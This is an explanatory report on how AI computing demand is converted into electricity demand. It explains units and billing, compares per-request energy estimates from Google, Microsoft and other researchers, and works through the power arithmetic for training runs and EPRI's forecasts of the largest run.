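# How AI computing demand is converted into electricity demand, power-supply plans and electricity prices

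## Units of computing, units of electricity, and the system that connects them

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a data centre as a building that houses and runs large computer systems, made up of servers that calculate, devices that store data and network equipment that moves it. Email, video streaming, online banking and artificial intelligence (AI) all run in data centres. In 2025 data centres consumed about 1.5% of the electricity generated worldwide, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The share is far higher where data centres cluster, at more than a fifth in Ireland and more than a quarter in the US state of Virginia.

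Planning for AI's part of that demand requires several conversions. A company that trains or runs AI models has to work out how many megawatts to request for the computing it plans to do. A utility then has to decide which power plants and lines those megawatts require, and someone has to pay for them. The electricity needed for a given piece of AI work depends on the hardware, the software and how people use both, all of which change from year to year. The term for this conversion, "compute-energy equivalence", can therefore mislead, because it suggests a fixed ratio like the one between calories and joules.

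### FLOP, tokens, training and inference

AI companies measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, process and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each token takes a certain number of FLOP, so a count of tokens can be converted into a count of calculations.

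During training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests, which range from a short question to a long job for an AI agent. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent leading-edge training run took about 10^26 FLOP and that a chatbot's response takes about 10^14, so one training run equals roughly a trillion responses. Developers also run experiments and train models that they abandon, and this work takes most of the research budget. The final training run took less than a quarter of that budget for the three developers that Ostrovsky compares.

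The calculations run on AI chips, which are processors built for this work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip running a real workload does not reach its full advertised speed, and the share of that speed it achieves is called chip utilisation.

Training and inference also load servers differently over a year. A training cluster runs near its limit for long stretches. Inference demand varies with user activity, so an operator has to install enough servers for the busiest hour, and many sit idle the rest of the time. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes in its model of US consumption that training servers average 80% of their maximum computing level and that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030. Both figures come from conversations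 with people in the industry. Hardly any measurements exist to check them, which weakens every estimate based on these figures.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total amount it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. A server that draws 1 kilowatt (kW) for a day uses 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

The same arithmetic works at any size. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where 1 TWh is a billion kWh. Engineers size cables, transformers and power plants for the highest load they must carry, while fuel consumption depends on total energy use. A news story about a "1 GW campus" therefore gives the site's size, but calculating its annual consumption also requires knowing how heavily it will run.

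### Why capacity, peak and average differ

A data centre's IT capacity is the maximum power its computing equipment is designed to draw, in megawatts. The site needs more power than that to run cooling and cover losses in its electrical system. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.45 for US data centres in 2024, and 1.145 for those that serve AI equipment. At these averages, a site whose computing equipment draws 100 MW would draw 145 MW in total, or 114.5 MW if it serves AI equipment.

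PUE alone is not enough to convert the power of AI chips into the power of a whole site, because the computing equipment also includes ordinary processors, memory and networking. *AI energy use*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, attributes about 40% of the power in an AI data centre to GPUs. The group therefore multiplies the rated power of chips by 2.5 to estimate the needs of a whole facility. Multiplying chip power only by a PUE of 1.145 would give less than half that figure.

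Next comes the difference between what equipment could draw and what it does draw. A server's rated power is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Smith and colleagues get from there to average power with a weighted sum:

average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

As a simplified example, if a server rated at 10 kW draws the full 10 kW at full load and 2 kW when idle, it averages 8.4 kW at 80% utilisation, the assumption for training, and 3.6 kW at 20% utilisation, the assumption for inference. The idle figure is disputed. Some industry experts told the Berkeley researchers that idle servers in commercial AI centres might draw half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly; a hardware architect at a large chip maker supported 20%. When the researchers raised both idle power and inference utilisation by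 ten percentage points, while keeping the number of servers the same, their estimate of US data-centre consumption in 2030 rose by a fifth.

A site's peak load is its highest demand over a period, and its load factor is its average demand divided by that peak. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study paid for by the data-centre company CloudHQ, puts the load factor of data centres at 80–90%, against 30–40% for homes. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only around 50% of their interconnection capacity, which is the power they request at the point where they join the grid, but add that nobody has documented this well.

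The two percentages are consistent because they have different denominators. Load factor divides a site's average draw by the peak it actually reaches, while the 50% figure divides the average draw by the capacity the operator requested. For example, a data centre with a 100 MW connection, an average draw of 50 MW and a load factor of 85% has a peak of about 59 MW. Its size can accurately be given as 100, 59 or 50 MW, depending on the measure. A utility that builds for 100 MW leaves equipment unused, and one that plans for 50 MW runs short at the peak.

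Part of the gap comes from deliberate spare capacity and maintenance. Part comes from timing, because operators fill their halls with servers over several years and often request an oversized connection at the start, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), similarly warns that actual peak demand is typically well below the maximum megawatts announced. A related ratio is IT power utilisation, which Rahkonen (2026) defines in *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* as the average annual power of the computing equipment divided by its potential maximum. The paper reports that this ratio is being considered for draft French tax rules and European Union design requirements for servers.

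Load can also change quickly even when the annual load factor is high. According to the IEA, the servers' load in an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

### Who does what, and what a bill pays for

Generators own power plants and sell their output. Transmission owners own the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. A utility delivers the electricity to customers through the lower-voltage distribution network and bills them for it. One company can hold several of these roles. Dominion Energy, in Virginia, owns power plants, transmission lines and a distribution network.

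The grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance across a region and, in many places, runs its electricity markets. PJM does this for all or part of 13 US states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. Regulators oversee these companies. In the United States, state commissions largely set and approve what customers pay, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, where generators sell to utilities and other suppliers. A tariff is the document that sets a customer's prices and terms of service, and a regulator must approve it. A data centre is usually classed as a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. US federal proceedings often use 20 MW as the threshold.

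A retail bill has four main parts: energy, capacity, transmission and distribution. The energy part pays for the kilowatt-hours, including the fuel. The capacity part pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and in PJM an auction sets its price. The transmission and distribution parts pay for the long-distance lines and the local network. Many bills merge energy and capacity into one "supply" line and the two networks into one "delivery" line. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour, whereas large customers commonly also pay a demand charge based on their highest draw in kilowatts. Prices are set to recover the utility's revenue requirement, the total it must collect in a year to cover its expenses and earn its permitted return. Much of that total is fixed regardless of consumption, so the cost per kilowatt-hour depends on load factor. A data centre with a 100 MW peak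 and a load factor of 85% buys about 745 million kWh a year, while homes with the same combined peak and a load factor of 35% buy about 307 million. The data centre therefore spreads the cost of 100 MW of plant and wires over 2.4 times as many kilowatt-hours. This helps other customers only if connecting the data centre does not require more expensive equipment than the system already has.

### The chain from requests to prices

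Put together, these units and institutions form a chain of five conversions.

1. **Requests and training runs into chips.** A company estimates the tokens or FLOP it has to process and divides by what a chip delivers in practice.
2. **Chips into facility megawatts.** Engineers add the other computing equipment, cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity.
3. **Facility megawatts into a regional forecast.** Utilities and grid operators judge which projects will go ahead, how quickly they will fill up and what they will draw at the hour of highest demand.
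4. **A forecast into generation and lines.** Planners add a reserve margin, the percentage by which available generating capacity exceeds forecast peak demand, and choose what to build or buy.
5. **Generation and lines into prices.** Markets price the energy and the capacity, and regulators divide the remaining costs among customers.

Analysts start their estimates at different points in the chain. Smith and colleagues start with shipments of servers and AI chips, and assume that servers with AI chips last five years. They then multiply the installed stock by average power and by PUE. EPRI starts with building projects and estimates how many will open. Neither starts with user requests, because no comprehensive statistics exist on how much people use AI.

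The electricity needed for a given amount of AI computing is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year. If both are right, better chips explain only a small part of the fall, and most of it comes from software, more efficient models and fuller use of the machines. Even so, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those devoted to AI used 50% more, because the number of users grew and they moved towards heavier work. Video generation, long reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecast based on last year's energy per task would miss both the efficiency gains, which reduce demand, and the shift to heavier tasks, which increases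 it.

### The scale in three figures

According to the IEA, the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. AI-focused centres used 155 TWh of this. The total excludes cryptocurrency mining. S&P Global's figures, which include mining, reach 788 TWh for the same year, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to mining. The IEA expects its total to roughly double by 2030; in November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported a projection of about 1,000 TWh.

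AI computing capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, close to the peak demand of New York State. The group counted the chips that the main manufacturers had sold since 2022, then multiplied by their rated power and by the factor of 2.5 for everything around them. The result is the power needed if all those chips ran at full power at the same time. The IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025 is equivalent to an average of about 18 GW. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI's is a maximum at the end of a year of fast growth, while the IEA's is an average across that year. Some AI chips are also in data centres that the IEA does not class as AI-focused.

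US data centres used 4–5% of the country's electricity in 2024, or 177–192 TWh according to EPRI. That is an average draw of 20–22 GW, including cooling. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts the centres' IT capacity that year at 35–44 GW, so average draw nationally was only about half of what the computing equipment could have taken. AI accounts for an estimated 15–25% of US data-centre electricity use.

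## Measuring the energy of one AI request

Engineers calculate the energy of one AI request by measuring the energy used by a server, or a fleet of servers, and dividing it by the work done. They can't meter a single request directly because a busy AI server works on dozens or hundreds of requests at the same time. The calculations are easiest in joules (J). One joule is the energy one watt delivers in one second, and 3,600 J make one watt-hour (Wh).

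### From server power to watt-hours

Anyone who wants a figure has to start by drawing a boundary around the equipment that counts. The narrowest boundary contains only the AI chips. A wider one takes in the rest of the server, with its ordinary processors, memory and fans. The widest also includes the machines that an operator keeps idle for surges and breakdowns, and the cooling and electrical losses that PUE measures. The next step is to record, under steady load, how much power the server draws and how many tokens it writes per second. Then:

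joules per token = server power × PUE × idle allowance ÷ tokens per second

The idle allowance is a multiplier, slightly above 1, that accounts for the energy used by reserve machines. Multiplying the resulting energy per token by the number of tokens in an answer gives the energy of the request.

If a server draws 10 kW and writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, it uses 1 J per token. Multiplying this by a PUE of 1.09 and an idle allowance of 1.1, both in line with Google's measurements described below, gives about 1.2 J. A 500-token answer then uses 600 J, or 0.17 Wh. A job in which an AI agent writes 150,000 tokens uses 180,000 J, or 50 Wh.

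The formula attributes all the energy to the tokens the model writes, although reading the user's input also takes energy. A model reads a prompt in one pass, processing all the tokens in parallel, and then writes its answer one token at a time, with a new pass for each. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used in both stages on Nvidia chips. In one test, they gave a small model, with about a billion parameters, 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens each. Reading the prompts and producing the first token of each answer took 319 J, or about 0.01 J per token read. Each further token written took about 0.35 J, some 35 times as much.

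In chat, where answers run to hundreds of tokens, writing the answer therefore uses most of the energy, and the formula works fairly well. It works poorly for an agent that reads a lot of code and changes three lines. If most of the 150,000 tokens in the example were input, the 50 Wh estimate would be far too high. An agent may also reread the same material at every step, unless the operator stores the results of earlier reading. Anyone quoting energy per token should say which tokens they counted.

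### What Google measured

In August 2025 Google published a measurement from its Gemini app, a commercial AI assistant. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, listed every model behind the app, including the supporting ones that classify and route prompts. They recorded the power of the machines running those models, added idle time and PUE, and divided the energy by the number of prompts over a day or longer. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

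| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host computers (ordinary processors and memory) | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other site overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The boundary leaves out the user's own device, the networks that carry the prompt and the training of the models.

Google's researchers also used a narrower method, which gave 0.10 Wh, to show how their result of 0.24 Wh compares with laboratory benchmarks. Counting only the AI chips lowers the result to 0.14 Wh. Using only the most efficient tenth of data centres, where the chips are busiest, lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

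Google's whole system uses about 1.7 times as much energy as its chips alone, but the ratio can be much higher elsewhere. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) reports measurements from a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips at a research data centre in Trieste. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B ran on two of the chips, they used 0.18 Wh per 1,000 tokens, while the facility as a whole used 0.81 Wh. The difference went to the six idle chips, the ordinary processors, fans, memory and other parts, and the facility's overhead (a PUE of around 1.4). Across all the tests, the facility used 2.4 to 4.6 times as much energy as the chip readings alone showed. The server had only 20 simulated users, so these ratios are weak evidence about a large commercial fleet, but they do show that no standard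 multiplier can safely convert a chip-only figure into a whole-system one.

Google also reported that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. The models improved partly because Google trained smaller ones to imitate larger ones, and a smaller model needs less computing for each token. The 33-fold fall therefore reflects a change in the models answering the typical prompt as well as better engineering, so it does not measure how quickly the energy needed for a fixed amount of computing fell.

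### Objections to the Google figure

Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average energy per prompt for one model. Google's researchers calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and took the figure for the model that served the prompt in the middle of the ranking. The method counts a long and a short prompt to the same model as using equal energy, so it hides much of the variation between prompts.

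The more serious complaint is that total energy use cannot be calculated from a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because small groups of prompts, with very many tokens or on underused machines, consume a disproportionate amount of energy, and their number changes over time. A mean would therefore fluctuate and would not represent ordinary use. That justifies using the median to describe ordinary use, but power planners need to know about the energy-intensive prompts, and Google published neither the mean nor the distribution. It could have published them without new measurements, since the method already requires the total energy and the prompt count for each model.

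The figure also covers only text prompts. Google gave no token counts, so outsiders cannot convert the figure to joules per token or compare it with another model on equal terms. In footnotes to the company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) add that the figure does not represent every text prompt or predict future performance, and that no independent third party verified the data.

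Even so, it remains the best-documented figure from a large commercial service. It comes from real traffic and covers more sources of energy use than earlier benchmarks did. By comparison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT request at 0.34 Wh in June 2025 without explaining what he had counted.

### Why busy servers use less energy per token

Operators group requests into batches, and the chip works on the whole batch at each step. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 chips and the newer B200. They found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A chip draws some power even when its circuits are idle, and it often waits for data to arrive from memory. A larger batch lets the chip do more work in the same time, which spreads that power over more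 tokens. The saving levels off once the chip is fully busy.

Larger batches use less energy per token, but users wait longer because each step takes more time. Chung and colleagues compared chips at several limits on the time between tokens, including 50 and 100 milliseconds. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes 25 or 50 seconds. An operator who promises the faster service has to run smaller batches and use more energy per token. The choice of chip can also depend on the time limit. B200s used less energy in 88% of the comparisons for language models, but under the tightest limit a group of older H100s sometimes used less.

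Memory also limits batch size. A model stores data on every token it has read or written, so longer answers take up more memory and fewer fit in a batch. Chung and colleagues ran Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 32B on a single B200, first for ordinary conversation and then for hard science questions that required long reasoning. The chip could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning jobs. Reasoning answers were 11 times as long and used twice the energy per token, so each answer took 2,192 J, 23 times the 95 J for a chat answer. Scaling up the chat figure by token count alone would have given less than half the actual energy.

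### Why joules per token can mislead

Every request carries some costs that do not depend on the length of the answer, mainly reading the prompt and setting up the job. Vellaisamy and colleagues write the energy of a batch as

energy = fixed energy + (tokens written per answer × energy per step)

In the test with 2,048-token prompts, the fixed part of the energy use was about 17 J per request, as much as writing 50 tokens. With prompts twice as long, lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per token, the usual measure of efficiency, from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, but it raised the energy of the whole batch about fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. A company's reported joules per token may therefore fall simply because its model's answers have become longer.

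For very long answers the trend reverses and energy per token rises, because the model has to process each new token in relation to all the earlier ones. A model with eight billion parameters used 0.55 J per token for answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 J per token for answers of 8,192. The worked example assumes a constant 1.2 J per token, so it would underestimate the agent job's energy use if the agent wrote all 150,000 tokens in one stretch.

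Long prompts also reduce the energy saved by batching. In tests with 10-token answers, a batch of 16 used about a sixth as much energy per token as a single request when prompts had 512 tokens, but only about 15% less when prompts had 4,096 tokens. The tests used small models and basic software and measured only the chips' energy use, so the joule figures do not apply to a commercial service. The pattern should still apply because it follows from how the models work.

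### Estimates from outside the data centre

Most companies publish nothing, and analysts then have to fill in the formula with assumptions. The most careful attempt comes from Microsoft. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modelled open models on a server with eight H100s and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. They assumed that it runs at around 70% of that maximum, took the tokens per second from Nvidia's tests of fully loaded servers, and let the PUE vary mostly between 1.05 and 1.40. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of power, PUE and answer length. For models with more than 200 billion parameters and a median answer of 300 tokens, the median came out at 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. With a median of 5,000 tokens it was 3.91 Wh. (An earlier version of the study, in which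 Oviedo and colleagues gave 0.34 and 4.32 Wh, is still online. That 0.34 has nothing to do with Altman's.)

Oviedo and colleagues also conclude that older estimates were high because they relied on artificial conditions, such as processing requests one at a time, which produce figures 4 to 20 times too high. A much-quoted 2023 figure of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT request assumed no batching. A public benchmark that handles one request at a time gave about 1 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, after an adjustment for number format. Tests under realistic load found 0.04–0.05 Wh for the same model.

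All the authors work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, but their method is open to inspection. Its main weaknesses are that it assumes busy servers, models the reading of input only roughly, and holds writing speed constant for very long answers, where real systems slow down. The authors say the constant speed probably makes their figures for very long answers too low. Their agreement with Google's 0.24 Wh supports little more than the order of magnitude, since Google disclosed neither the length of its answers nor its mix of models.

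Estimates of this kind are less reliable when the analyst can see only the customer's side of the service. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 commercial services that run GPT-OSS-120B. They multiplied the chips' rated power by an assumed 70% and by a regional PUE, then divided by the speed they observed, to get 0.18 to 0.62 J per token. Pasianotto and colleagues metered the same model in Trieste and found 2.9 to 3.9 J per token for the whole facility, about 5 to 20 times as much.

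Part of that gap is real, because 20 users cannot keep an eight-chip server as busy as a commercial operator can. The rest is hard to explain because an outsider does not know how many chips serve the model or how many other customers share them. Rated power is also a poor guide to actual power. With all eight chips assigned to the model, the Trieste server drew about 4.1 kW, judging by its energy per token and its speed. Servers of its class are rated at around 11 kW, so the customary assumption of 70% of rated power would have given 7.7 kW, almost twice as much. Errors in power and speed can cancel out or compound, and a reader cannot tell which has happened from the final number. Units are another source of error. Gao and colleagues write in one passage that a token takes 0.1–1 Wh on an H100, which is at least 360 J and hundreds of times the values in their own results.

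### Text, reasoning, agents and video

So far "a request" has mostly meant a question and a short written answer. The IEA's 2026 report gives separate figures for other uses. Ritchie summarises them in *How much electricity does AI consume?* as 0.05 Wh for a medium-length text request, about 0.3 Wh for a long one, and several to tens of watt-hours for requests that involve reasoning, agents or both. The IEA's agent task consists of four to six consecutive calls to the model.

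These figures cover only the chips. Ritchie doubles them to allow for the rest of the data centre, which puts text requests between 0.1 and 0.6 Wh. The chip figures come from AI Energy Score, the benchmark that handled one request at a time when Google's and Microsoft's researchers examined it in 2025. If the newer tests kept that setting, the figures for agents and reasoning are probably too high for a busy commercial service. The gap between simple and complex requests is more reliable than the absolute values, because Chung and colleagues found a similar gap with realistic batches.

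| Type of request | Energy | Equipment counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium text request | 0.05 Wh | AI chips | IEA, in Ritchie |
| Chat answer, 717 tokens on average | 0.05 Wh | AI chips | Chung and colleagues |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Whole facility, with idle machines | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Long text request | 0.3 Wh | AI chips | IEA, in Ritchie |
| Reasoning answer, 6,988 tokens on average | 1.3 Wh | AI chips | Chung and colleagues |
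| Long answer, median 5,000 tokens | 3.9 Wh | Server and cooling | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Reasoning or agent task | Several to tens of Wh | AI chips | IEA, in Ritchie |
| One generated video | 7–320 Wh | AI chips | Chung and colleagues |

Epoch AI's figure of about 0.6 Wh per request includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it belongs in a separate category. It matches the top of Ritchie's range for text only by coincidence. Including development is useful for estimating the total energy needed to develop and run AI, but less useful for deciding whether to send one more request, since the model has already been trained.

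The energy an individual uses on AI depends far more on the type of request than on the exact figure for a text request. Ritchie estimates that a hundred ordinary questions use about 30 Wh. Someone who runs an agent 24 times a day, at 100 Wh per run, uses 2.4 kWh a day. That is enough to run a tumble dryer for one cycle, and about 7% of the average American's daily share of national electricity use.

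### Which figure to use

A median with a wide boundary, like Google's, is useful for estimating how much energy an ordinary question uses. An engineer choosing between models needs joules per token at a stated speed and answer quality. Because this measure can still favour a model that uses little energy but gives wrong answers, Gao and colleagues divide the energy by the share of answers that are correct. They estimate that the energy per correct answer differs 6.2-fold between services that run the same model.

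For an operator with a fixed power supply, joules per token determines the maximum output. A data hall with 10 MW for its servers, at 1 J per token, can generate at most 10 million tokens a second. *Position* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and other institutions, builds this limit into a formula and multiplies it by a utilisation factor, citing observed values of 0.3 to 0.7. At those values, the hall would average 3 to 7 million tokens a second. The paper calls for every efficiency figure to be published with the PUE, utilisation and service target behind it, which would have settled several of the disagreements above.

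Multiplying a published figure per request by the number of users can give a utility a total that is far off, and the Microsoft simulation shows this can happen even when every input is known. A billion requests a day at the median of 0.31 Wh would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, which makes 0.41 GWh. But adding up the simulated requests one by one gives 0.73 GWh, because the long answers raise the mean to almost twice the median. If one request in ten is a 5,000-token request, the total rises to 1.7 GWh. They expect better models, software and chips to reduce that to about 0.8 GWh, although using less energy per request may also lead people to make more requests.

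Chatbot questions also account for very little of the electricity that AI uses. Ritchie supposes that the world sends 10 billion text requests a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, which would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) similarly estimates that simple AI text requests would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional web search. On Ritchie's estimate, the remaining 98% goes to some mixture of training, image and video generation, business software, agents, and the AI inside search results, advertising and social media feeds. Companies do not disclose how much each uses. A billion agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each would use 36.5 TWh a year, ten times as much as Ritchie's 10 billion questions, but there is no public count of such tasks.

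## Calculating the power needed for a training run or an AI campus

Outsiders can estimate the electricity for a training run more easily than the electricity for the world's AI requests, because a run is a single job that occupies one set of chips for a few months. The calculation starts from the total FLOP of the run, the peak speed of each chip, the chip utilisation and the length of the run:

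number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × chip utilisation × seconds)

The power a facility needs is the number of chips multiplied by the watts per chip, including each chip's share of server, network and cooling power and of electrical losses.

### One run, step by step

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be slightly larger than the one for Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper prepared by Epoch AI, puts Grok 3 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of it, the chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Finishing the run in that time would therefore take about 145,000 chips.

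An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but its share of an eight-chip server's 10.2 kW maximum is 1,275 watts. Cooling and electrical losses add another 10%, bringing the total to 1.4 kW per chip. A campus with 145,000 chips therefore needs about 200 MW, and running them for 100 days takes at most 490 GWh. If the servers average around 70% of rated capacity, an estimate EPRI cites, the energy used falls to about 340 GWh.

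Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Case | Chips | Facility power | Maximum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 40% utilisation, 100 days, 1.4 kW per chip | 145,000 | 203 MW | 486 GWh |
| The same at 30% utilisation | 193,000 | 270 MW | 648 GWh |
| The same over 200 days | 72,000 | 101 MW | 486 GWh |
| The same at 1.75 kW per chip | 145,000 | 253 MW | 608 GWh |
| Newer B200 chips at 2.5 kW per chip | 64,000 | 159 MW | 382 GWh |

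Doubling the length of the run halves the power but leaves the energy unchanged. A developer that cannot get a large enough grid connection can therefore train for longer, at the risk of releasing its model later than its competitors. Utilisation affects both power and energy. EPRI considers 30–40% typical for training, so 40% is at the top of that range.

Grok 3 can serve as a rough check on the formula. It trained for perhaps 120 days, and at 40% utilisation the formula gives about 96,000 chips. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s. The check is partly circular, because analysts often estimate the FLOP of an undisclosed run from the number of chips and the running time. A more useful figure is the peak capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which was around 150 MW for those 100,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each.

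### Why estimates of watts per chip differ

The 1.75 kW in the table is an H100's 700 watts multiplied by 2.5, because Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for 40% of total power. Epoch AI derived that share by multiplying three overheads, all at peak load. The rest of the server raises the power by a factor of 1.53, network switches and management computers outside the servers by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. The product is 2.44, slightly below the rounded 2.5.

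Most of the gap between 1.4 and 1.75 kW comes from cooling, which adds 10% to the server's power in the lower estimate and 40% in the higher one. The 40% comes from Epoch AI's peak PUE (the ratio at maximum load) of 1.4, an average from two industry sources. For the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI normally assumes a PUE of about 1.2. With that value and the same server and network overheads, a 700-watt chip needs 1.47 kW, close to the lower estimate and to Colossus's 1.5 kW. Ritchie reports that GPUs can take 50–60% of the energy in these companies' data centres. The 1.4 kW estimate implies a similar share, 50%.

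The two estimates also describe different servers. Epoch AI took its overheads from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which the parts around the GPU use less power relative to the GPU than in an H100 server. Applying Epoch AI's network and cooling factors to the H100 server's 1,275 watts would give about 2 kW, so 1.75 kW is not an upper limit for the H100.

Peak PUE is the right choice for sizing a grid connection. Average PUE is better for estimating energy use over a year, because cooling usually needs less power than it does on the hottest day. Multiplying 1.75 kW by the hours in a run will therefore probably overestimate the run's energy use.

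### What changes with newer chips

Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 and is rated at 1,000 watts. The same run would need 64,000 B200s. If each takes 2.5 kW including all overheads, the facility needs about 159 MW, compared with 253 MW for H100s on the same basis. Because the B200 uses more power per chip but less per calculation, a site's electricity demand can't be estimated well from the number of chips without knowing the chip model.

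Less precise arithmetic could reduce the power needed further. Developers have trained most recent models with 16-bit numbers, and newer chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit ones. In theory, that could halve the power again. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full benefit, because lower precision can harm the model or reduce utilisation, and developers may use the extra speed to train a larger model.

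OpenAI's operating data centre in Abilene, Texas, supports the estimate for newer chips. It has eight buildings, each designed for 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI estimates the site's IT capacity at 824 MW, which is about 2.1 kW per chip, or 2.9 kW with a peak PUE of 1.4. It also estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, so each H100's worth of computing takes about 1.1 kW at the same PUE. At that rate, the training run in the worked example would need about 164 MW. The whole site could finish the run in two weeks at 40% utilisation.

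### How EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the largest run

*Scaling Intelligence* applies the same arithmetic to growth rates. If the compute for the largest training run quadruples in a year, the power it needs also quadruples, unless chips do more calculations per joule or the run lasts longer:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

With compute growing 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, power grows 2.27 times a year. This is close to the 2.2 times a year that the researchers measured from the hardware behind leading models since 2018. They then estimated how each rate would change by 2030:

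| Quantity | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 times |
| Chip energy efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of a run | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Resulting power | 2.2 times | 2.2–2.9 times |

The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of two historical trends, one for a broad set of GPUs and one for nine leading AI chips. The higher figure also includes a doubling over five years from the switch to 8-bit numbers. A simulation that drew random combinations from the assumed ranges gave a median growth of 2.6 times a year, with 80% of the results between 2.2 and 2.9.

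The forecast exceeds the historical rate mainly because the researchers expect training runs to lengthen more slowly than before. Many runs already last about 100 days. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would produce worse results than one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished on the same day. Competition pushes developers to keep runs much shorter than that. If run length grows only 15% a year, it reaches about 200 days in 2030, and developers have to get the rest of the extra compute from larger clusters.

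Power that grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year increases by a factor of 52 to 205 over five years. The fitted trend is about 80 MW at the start of 2025, which leads to 4–16 GW at the start of 2030. EPRI's text describes the baseline as around 100 MW, but that would give 5–21 GW, and starting from Colossus's 150 MW would give 8–31 GW. Raising the starting point from 80 MW to 150 MW therefore almost doubles the result at any given growth rate.

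EPRI acknowledges that the three growth rates may depend on one another. A developer that cannot make its training runs longer might accept slower growth in compute instead of building a larger cluster, and the higher forecasts would then be overestimates. More efficient chips might also lead developers to do more training instead of using less power. The white paper therefore also presents a simpler forecast, which continues the historical growth of 2.2 times a year and gives the 4 GW at the bottom of the range.

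Leading AI supercomputers, a category that includes some machines built for scientific research, suggest an even lower figure. Their power has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year. EPRI calls this rate roughly consistent with its historical baseline, but the difference compounds over five years. At 1.95 times a year, 80 MW would become about 2.3 GW, little more than half of the lowest forecast.

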